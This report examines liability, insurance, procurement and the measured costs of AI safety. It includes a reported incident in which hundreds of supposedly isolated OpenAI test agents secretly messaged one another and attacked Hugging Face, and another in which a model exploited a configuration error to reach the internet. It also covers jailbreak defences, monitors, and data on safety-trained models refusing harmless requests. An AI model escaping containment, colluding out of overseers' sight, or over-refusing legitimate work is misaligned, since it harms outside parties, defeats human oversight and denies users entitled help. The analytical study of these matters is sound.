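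In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old. The change immediately applied to about 65% of the fleet. Cessna and Beech, which had left the market over liability, soon began building small planes again (Helland and Tabarrok 2008, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*).

Helland and Tabarrok used the law to test whether owners and pilots take more care when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. This is usually hard to measure because a change in liability also affects the manufacturer's behaviour, but here the manufacturer had built the plane 18 years earlier and could do little to change it. Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared accidents before and after the manufacturer's liability for each plane ended.

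Tabarrok reported in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%. Owners retired older planes, flew less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Much of the improvement came from changes in how much and when people flew, so safety per hour of flying improved by less than 13.6%, and owners gave up some flights they would have valued.

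This does not show that manufacturers would build safe planes without any liability, since they remained liable for each new plane's first 18 years. The liability that the law removed had given them little reason to be careful. A company designing a plane gives little weight to lawsuits decades away, and paying for a crash of a 1946 model does nothing to improve the next plane it designs. The cost was also unilateral, because it fell on the oldest manufacturers, such as Cessna, and not on newcomers with no old planes in the air.

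### When suppliers walked away from medical implants

In medicine, liability sometimes drove away suppliers that had no part in designing the faulty product. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials and had plenty of money. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits.

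Implants were a tiny part of the business of DuPont and other large suppliers, so many stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used difference-in-differences to compare patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products' own failures might have discouraged inventors. Patenting of the remaining implants, such as heart valves and artificial joints, fell by 36%. Patenting by American firms also fell relative to that by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States.

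Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer faulty implants. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting recovered four to five years later. As this episode shows, when the firm that caused the harm cannot pay (the judgment-proof problem), victims look for a company that can, and that company may find it easier to leave the market than to make the product safer.

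Most evidence on liability and innovation is more favourable. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies in which greater liability went with more research and patenting, perhaps because firms invested in safer designs. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), covers 37 mass lawsuits against medical device makers between 1995 and 2020. During a lawsuit, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendant introduced 40% fewer new products in the affected category. Competitors in that category also slowed down, though by less. Launches recovered once the lawsuit ended, patenting did not fall, and products launched afterwards had fewer and less severe adverse events. Liability is meant to bring about this kind of improvement, though some of it might have come with time anyway.

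### What insurance can add

Insurance can correct the judgment-proof problem or make it worse. Suppose the firm with $1 billion in assets buys a policy that covers the full $10 billion of damage. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. If the insurer can see that the firm has adopted the safety measure, it can cut the premium to $50 million.

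| Firm with $1 billion in assets | What the safety measure saves it each year |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $5 million |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can see the measure | $50 million |
| Full insurance, but the insurer cannot see it | Nothing |

In the second case, the firm's incentive matches the value to society. In the third, the incentive is weaker than with no insurance, because the firm pays the same premium however careless it is. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard.

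The firm will not buy such a policy by choice, because it would pay $100 million a year to avoid its own expected loss of only $10 million. Governments therefore have to require the insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that a requirement can also keep firms with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

From 2001, Texas made oil and gas drillers, which can pollute groundwater, buy insurance against damage they could not pay for themselves. Small drillers then broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers, which already had the assets to pay, did not change. The small drillers with the worst records left the market, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, according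 to Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019).

Careful firms gained business when their rivals had to pay for risk, which is the reverse of a race to the bottom. But oil firms can also avoid liability by selling their wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that owners often sell low-earning wells, and that the buyers tend to be firms with lower revenue. These wells are less likely to be plugged when production ends, which leaves a risk of pollution. A rule that covers today's owner may fail if a weaker firm can take over the liability.

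### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer that pays for accidents has good reason to prevent them. The classic example is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, the year after boiler explosions on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people on the Mississippi. Its engineers inspected the boilers it insured, and it could refuse to cover dangerous ones.

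Boilers suited this approach well because an inspector could find corrosion or a faulty valve, and failures were common enough for the company to learn what caused them. Explosions later became rare, but better steel and legal codes also contributed, and researchers cannot cleanly isolate the insurers' effect.

Nuclear accidents are much rarer and can be far more expensive. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor has to buy the most private liability insurance available, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any costs above it.

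The shared payment gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety, which the nuclear operators' institute also encouraged. The private insurers also inspect plants. But the cap on liability has the same effect as a limit on the operator's assets in the liability formula. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, so the American scheme would cover less than a tenth of the cost of a similar disaster. For accidents that large, the owner's incentive to take care comes mainly from the regulator and the fear of losing the plant.

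Insurers sometimes fail as private regulators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews cases in which they underpriced risk to win customers, failed to cooperate on common standards, or encouraged clients to tick boxes instead of reducing risk. After a cyberattack, for example, lawyers working for the insurer and its client may discourage a detailed written report because victims could use it in court. That protects the client but stops other companies from learning what went wrong.

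Competition can make insurers lenient, as it did New York's emissions garages. An insurer at least pays when its leniency leads to an accident, but if accidents are rare, it may collect premiums for years before that happens.

### Could insurers make advanced AI safer?

Trout applies these lessons to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Trout argues that insurance adds the least discipline when a product harms its own users, because customers and the company's reputation already provide some. It could add the most for catastrophes that harm outsiders, such as an AI system that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

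Trout sees significant potential here but doubts that the market will realise it unaided. Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement for a few large developers to insure against catastrophes. Ideally, a single specialised insurer would cover them all, perhaps a mutual owned by the developers it insures. It could pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone, and developers could not shop around for a more lenient insurer. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns outright, since the developer would still bear the risk.

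The argument is theoretical, and Trout does not estimate how much harm such a scheme would prevent. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. The biggest doubt is whether an insurer could judge how careful a developer is. Boiler inspectors knew what a dangerous boiler looked like, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. If the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, compulsory cover would weaken their incentives to take care, as in the last row of the table. Developers' liability is also unsettled, and California's suit against OpenAI is still an early test of what they owe the public.

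### AI insurance in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The exclusions define generative AI broadly enough to include any system trained on data that can produce text, images, sound, video or code.

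Insurers can use three forms to exclude AI-related claims. The widest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for injury and damage under the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that more insurers were filing with state regulators to use these forms. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November such exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies.

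Insurers have reason to worry about AI because one faulty system can make the same mistake in thousands of places, so claims that would normally arrive separately could all arrive at once. Lyons gives the example of a factory vision system that approves an entire run of defective products.

Other insurers saw a chance to sell AI cover. In October, Snape (2026) reported in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that dedicated AI policies were gaining ground. CFC, a British insurer, added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy after its competitor Beazley launched such cover, according to McGee (2026) in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*. But in September the market was still divided and had no clear standard, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Allen (2026) argued in a paper for a Washington think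 tank, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, that the government should help a market develop.

Under a blanket exclusion, a business cannot get a cheaper premium by using safer AI. It must still pay for its own mistakes, which encourages care if it has the assets to pay. A small company that could not pay lacks that incentive, and no insurer is checking what it does.

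These policies mostly concern businesses that use AI. Developers' largest risks may be impossible to insure at present. In its October 2026 share filing, Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also disclosed that it had promised to cover other parties' losses without limit, and that insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

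### How a large customer can pay for safety

A customer can reward safety before an accident by buying only from firms that provide it. In the two-firm example, a firm earns about 52 more by skipping the safety measure. A government contract that added more than that in profit would make using the measure more profitable, if the government offered it only to firms that used the measure on everything they sold. If the firm could make a safer version just for the government, its other customers would get no benefit.

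In the mid-1980s the US government helped revive the airbag by ordering about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's-side airbags. General Motors had sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags in the 1970s before giving up, and carmakers doubted that buyers would pay for them. Ford had to develop and test the equipment to fill the government's order, and afterwards offered it to the public.

The order was less than 0.1% of a year's American car sales, so its direct effect on profits was small. It mattered more than its size suggests because much of an airbag's cost is development, which a company pays for once, and because government drivers tested the equipment on ordinary roads. But the airbag's later success can't be attributed to the order, because in 1984 the government also issued a rule that pushed carmakers towards airbags or automatic seat belts, and in 1991 Congress made airbags compulsory.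 American regulators estimate that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017.

Britain has used a similar method for computer security. Since 2014, its central government has required suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to hold a certificate called Cyber Essentials. To get it, a supplier must have five basic protections, including firewalls, prompt software updates and limits on who can use important accounts. The government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. That figure surely exaggerates the effect, because the certificates were not assigned at random, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, and a company that seeks one probably takes security more seriously to begin with.

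Building standards provide better evidence that purchasing rules can spread beyond the government. The economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied Californian cities that required new public buildings to meet an environmental standard. Private developers in those cities also adopted the standard more often than developers in similar cities, and more local architects and builders trained in it. Safety standards could spread the same way, because suppliers that have learned to meet a public requirement can offer the same thing to other customers more cheaply.

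### Rules for buying AI

The main American rules for 2026 come from memos that the White House budget office issued in 2025. When a federal agency uses AI for decisions that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, it must test the system first, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, although officials can grant waivers. Contracts put out to bid since October 2025 must also let agencies carry out these checks, and vendors may not train their models on non-public government data without permission.

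Another memo in December 2025 told agencies to require accuracy and "ideological neutrality" from the language models they buy. The European Commission has published model contract terms for public buyers of AI, but their use is voluntary.

These rules reward developers whose systems are easy to test and monitor in a particular job. They do little to reward precautions against a catastrophe during development, because an agency buys a finished system and checks how it performs in the agency's own work. Purchasing rules could also require evidence of those precautions, much as Britain asks suppliers for a security certificate. But a government can also use its buying power against a developer's own safety limits, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI.

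## How large is the alignment tax measured so far?

Whether an insurance discount or government contract is big enough to reward safety depends on what the safety costs. For AI, researchers have measured lost performance, extra computing power and wrongly refused requests. Estimates of compliance costs are much rougher, and developers publish almost nothing about what they spend on safety. These figures describe today's safety measures, and Leike expects more capable models to need new ones.

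### Early language models

Amanda Askell and her colleagues at Anthropic reported some of the first measurements of the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Before each task, they gave language models sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This made small models worse at some standard tests but did little or no damage to large models' performance.

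Ouyang and colleagues found a clearer loss when they trained GPT-3 on human ratings to produce InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The model became worse at reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training reduced the losses but did not remove all of them. The new training used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3.

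### Reasoning models

Newer models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and science but can also make them less safe. Simple safety training can undo much of this gain in ability.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested for an alignment tax in s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, contained a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, while another, SafeChain, contained long reasoning before the answer.

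Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's average score on three mathematics and science tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. The ordinary model it was developed from had scored 40.8%, so ten minutes of safety training on eight chips erased the entire gain from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of dangerous requests.

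Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found an even larger loss in a smaller version of the model. They tried to reduce the loss by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training it on them. The two teams used different sets of reasoning tests, so the table's figures are best compared within rows.

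| Model and safety examples | Reasoning score, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 63.4% → 32.5% | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | 63.4% → 56.3% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8% → 18.5% | 55.1% → 1.2% |
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal, rewritten | 57.8% → 48.7% | 55.1% → 1.9% |

A safety measure can also make a model less capable without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained a third model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, it scored 8 points lower on a graduate-level science test and gave harmful answers slightly more often.

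These losses are probably larger than those commercial developers face. Both teams trained a finished reasoning model on safety examples alone, and Huang and colleagues call their own procedure simplified. They quote DeepSeek's description of how it made its R1 model, which includes a final stage that works on safety and reasoning together.

### Reducing the loss

Xie and colleagues think reasoning suffers because another model or a person usually writes the safety examples, so training on them pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning as well as teaching it to refuse harmful requests. They found that the model kept more of its ability as they raised the share of rewritten examples. Huang and colleagues had seen a hint of this earlier, when a model built with DeepSeek's help lost only 1 point on the science test after training on SafeChain, which a DeepSeek model had written.

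Rewriting cut the loss with DirectRefusal from 39 points to 9, but with STAR-1, a more carefully written set, the loss fell only from 17 points to 14. Rewriting also weakened some of the protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With DirectRefusal, the share of safe responses on a jailbreak test dropped from 98.8% to 91.2%.

Another approach is to change less of the model. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) left the original parameters alone and trained a small add-on. The resulting models were about as safe as fully retrained ones and reasoned almost as well as before. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that averaging a model's parameters from before and after safety training also helps, though a slight loss remained in earlier studies.

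Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, came closest to removing the loss. They trained models on safety and reasoning problems at the same time. At each step, they calculated which change to the parameters would most improve safety (s) and which would most improve reasoning (r). If the two conflicted, they removed the part of the safety change that worked against reasoning:

adjusted s = s − [min(0, s·r) / |r|²] × r

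Suppose a model had only two parameters, with r = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 2). The first component of s would undo the reasoning change, so the formula removes it and keeps the rest of the safety improvement, (0, 2). This prevents a loss only when the steps are small, because larger steps can have effects that the calculation leaves out.

| Model | Average reasoning and knowledge score | Average safety score |
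|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 → 47.4 | 31.0 → 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 → 73.8 | 65.8 → 94.3 |

The small gains don't show that safety training improved the models' reasoning. One of the five tests in the average has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the average by 0.67 points, more than the 14-billion model's whole gain. The 7-billion model's average also includes a 6-point drop on one of the two coding tests. Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

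However, safety training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered this to 22.3% but made the model slightly less safe. The reasoning score in the table seems to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores match exactly. So the method almost eliminates the loss on reasoning tests, but a customer with an innocent question about poisons might still find the model much less useful.

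### How safety training can make a product more valuable

A language model that has had only its initial training continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. The training that teaches it to avoid harmful answers usually also teaches it to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some test scores fell, but the alignment tax was negative when measured by people's preferences, which are closer to what customers pay for.

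The alignment tax also seems to depend on model size. When Anthropic trained models to be helpful and harmless in 2022, small models got worse at standard tests while large ones got better.

Businesses also have their own reasons to want a safe model. A bank does not want its customer service system to insult people or reveal their account details, so it may pay more for a model that reliably does neither. But the bank gains much less from a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon.

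### The computing cost of classifiers

In addition to safety training, developers run classifiers, separate systems that read conversations and block dangerous ones. Every conversation passes through them, so their cost grows with use.

Anthropic has published the best figures on how the alignment tax changes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company's first prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it still raised computing costs by 23.7%.

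That version checked users' messages and the model's answers separately, so attackers could hide a dangerous request by splitting it up or using code words. Anthropic then built a classifier that read both together. It halved successful jailbreaks but increased computing by 50%.

The next version solved the overhead problem by checking conversations in two stages. A probe that needs very little compute first examines calculations the model has already made while writing its answer, and only suspicious conversations go to the classifier, which needs much more. If the probe uses 0.1% of the model's compute and passes 3% of conversations to a classifier that uses 30%, the total overhead is 0.1% + 3% × 30%, or 1%. Anthropic's actual overhead is also about 1%, and *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the accompanying research paper, reports that the system uses a fortieth as much compute as the classifier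 that read everything.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion in 2025 on computing to serve its customers and earned $4.5 billion in revenue. At that scale, a 23.7% overhead on all traffic would cost about $640 million a year, or 14% of revenue, while a 1% overhead would cost $27 million, or 0.6%.

The protection did not get worse as it got cheaper. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the new system and no universal jailbreak, meaning a jailbreak that works for many different requests. But Anthropic was evaluating its own product. These classifiers also mainly guard against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and covering more dangers would cost more.

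### Refusing harmless requests

Anthropic's first full version refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The later version refused 0.05% in a month of real use.

Refusals are spread unevenly across traffic, which an overall average doesn't show. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how often Claude models refused to assess biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless.

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
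|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

The alignment tax would be very high for a biologist who uses Sonnet 5 for this work, but most other users would never notice it. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins and far fewer harmless sequences, so a model can be cautious without refusing a third of legitimate work.

Content moderators face a similar problem, because they need a model to read offensive material. *GMP* (2026), a test of content moderation, found that OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 20B failed to respond to over 90% of the items. The researchers attribute this to the model's safety training, but most of the failures were blank answers, which could also have a technical cause.

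### Complying with AI laws

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models. A code of practice explains how to meet them. The most detailed public estimate of the cost is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published by The Future Society, a think tank that wanted stricter rules. The analysis assumed that each new model would need five extra staff for at least three months, two rounds of outside testing, technical documents and a quality management system.

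| Computing power used for training (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The share falls because investment grows far faster than the cost of compliance. The share is so low partly because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips in the investment, though a developer can reuse them for later models. It put compliance for GPT-4 at about €1 million, or 0.22% of a €457 million investment. OpenAI's chief executive has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and compliance would be about 1% of that.

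The estimate also covered a European Parliament draft rather than the final law, and the code's safety chapter may be more demanding than that draft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". Even so, the cost would have to be many times higher to matter much to a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. Ten models at €1.4 million each would cost about 0.4% of that.

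The evidence for the American laws is weaker. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.01% of either Anthropic's training spending or its revenue in 2025.

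Asking chatbots is a poor substitute for asking companies. In an earlier exercise published by AEI, a think tank that favours light regulation, chatbots' estimates for a California rule on risk assessments ranged from 90 to 580 hours, while the official figure was 120. But Rinehart opposes the New York law, so a biased choice of method would probably have produced a higher result.

Rinehart's figures describe the June 2025 version of the bill, which still required regular outside audits. New York has since rewritten it to resemble California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of the cost of complying with SB 53, but a company that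 has done the work for one state can reuse most of it for the other.

Small firms largely escape these two laws, which are not meant for them. Both laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026).

The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, apply to small firms too. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that compliance could make up as much as 17% of the cost of an AI system, or €400,000 for some systems. A €400,000 bill would equal a fifth of revenue for a firm with €2 million in revenue. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, before the draft law covered general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence about costs at companies like Anthropic.

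The EU has responded by easing the rules. In November 2025 it proposed extending some of the relief for small firms to slightly larger ones, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, part of the burden came from late technical standards, which left companies unsure how to comply.

### How much do developers spend on safety?

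No leading developer publishes a reliable figure for safety's share of its staff, spending or computing power. Epoch AI's breakdown of AI companies' spending separates computing power used for research from computing power used to serve customers, but has no category for safety. It lacks one even for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they went public.

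In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people at $1 million a year each, safety staff across the industry would cost $300 million a year, about 3% of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic alone spent in 2025. This figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and it leaves out the computing power safety researchers use.

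Companies' promises are also a poor guide to the size of the tax. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. OpenAI disbanded the team the following year, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received that much.

Even an honest company would struggle to calculate the share of its resources that goes to safety, because some work also serves commercial ends. Training on human ratings makes a model both safer and easier to sell, and a security engineer protects trade secrets as well as the public. Counting research papers would not settle the figure, because companies choose what to publish and one paper may take a week or a year. A small share could mean either that safety costs little or that the company is neglecting it.

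### The measurements compared

| Cost | Size | Source | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ability, simple safety training | Loss of 7 to 39 points | Huang and colleagues; Xie and colleagues | Newer methods avoid much of it |
| Reasoning ability, newer methods | From a loss of 16 points to no clear loss | Xie and colleagues; Sun and colleagues | Falling |
| Computing power for classifiers | 23.7%, later about 1% | Anthropic | Falling quickly |
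| Harmless requests refused, all traffic | 0.38%, later 0.05% | Anthropic | Falling |
| Harmless biological sequences refused | 0% to 38%, depending on the model | *BioFirewall* | Unclear |
| EU compliance, large developers | 0.07% to 1.34% of investment in a model | The Future Society | Share falls as models get more expensive, but the final rules may cost more |
| EU compliance, high-risk systems | Up to 17% of a system's cost | *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* | The EU is easing the rules |
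| RAISE Act compliance | About 0.01% of yearly training spending | Calculated from Rinehart | Probably lower since the amendments |
| SB 53 compliance | No estimate, probably similar to RAISE | – | Unknown |
| Safety's share of staff and spending | Unknown, perhaps a few percent | Calculated from Olson and Epoch AI | Unknown |

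## Has caution cost AI companies business?

A developer may know what a safety measure costs without knowing whether adopting it will drive customers away. An early test came in 2026, when OpenAI twice paused some of its training while at least one major competitor carried on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the safeguards the company now uses. It keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them closely when its own staff begin using them, and tries to prevent misuse after release. OpenAI tightened many of these safeguards only after its AI agents had attacked another company.

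### What the Hugging Face break-in cost

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It resumed some of this work fairly quickly, but a significant amount was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the company's new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. Anthropic's latest classifiers add only about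 1%, but they look for dangerous conversations, while OpenAI's monitors follow an agent's whole sequence of actions.

The break-in also led OpenAI to review its models' past activity and tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

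Nobody has published a total for these losses, and the lawsuit may fail. But the losses make it harder to estimate what caution costs, because some of OpenAI's delays came from repairing safeguards that had failed.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. The company had already slowed the release of one model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

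GPT-6 Astra still came out in early September, and customers used it heavily. OpenAI had more demand than its chips could handle. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan to save computing power for existing ones.

The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. After a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had cut frontier training off from the internet. On September 28 it also held back a finished upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance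 against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

Business was worse after this pause. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's plan. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report that cited anonymous sources, as relayed in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

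The two pauses could explain roughly 40% of the shortfall, if each day of paused training delayed revenue growth by a day. OpenAI was 20% below plan, so it had expected about $62.5 billion. That means it had planned to add $12.5 billion in two months, or around $200 million a day. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, so they would account for about $5 billion.

That is probably an overestimate, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models and the first pause ended well before growth stalled. But the calculation leaves out the longer delay to the largest training run and any sales lost by holding back GPT-6.1.

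The Journal's sources, however, blamed the shortfall at least partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. One early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding, and Google's new Neon model was also gaining users. Lost training time may have made GPT-6.2 weaker, but there is no public evidence that it did. OpenAI's troubles also began before the first pause. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) described them on the day OpenAI announced that pause.

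### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 with AI safety as its focus. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). It removed that promise from the policy on February 24, 2026.

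Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that it had introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and "at reasonable costs", but expected it might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models without collective action. For example, RAND had concluded in a report that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also found that it often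 couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had become dangerous, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Meanwhile, governments had turned their attention to competitiveness.

The new policy separates the measures that Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. In effect, Anthropic will commit to the second group only if its competitors bear the cost too. OpenAI had made its own commitments conditional in April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

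Anthropic weakened a commitment partly because of what it expected competitors to do, which looks like the start of a race to the bottom. But it gave up a promise about future models, not a safeguard already in use, and it did not say that the promise had lost it any customers. The employee who led the revision also wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

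The original policy had also encouraged other companies to do more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some developers added classifiers to block help with biological weapons.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic's clearest loss of business came from a customer that objected to its limits on the use of Claude. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

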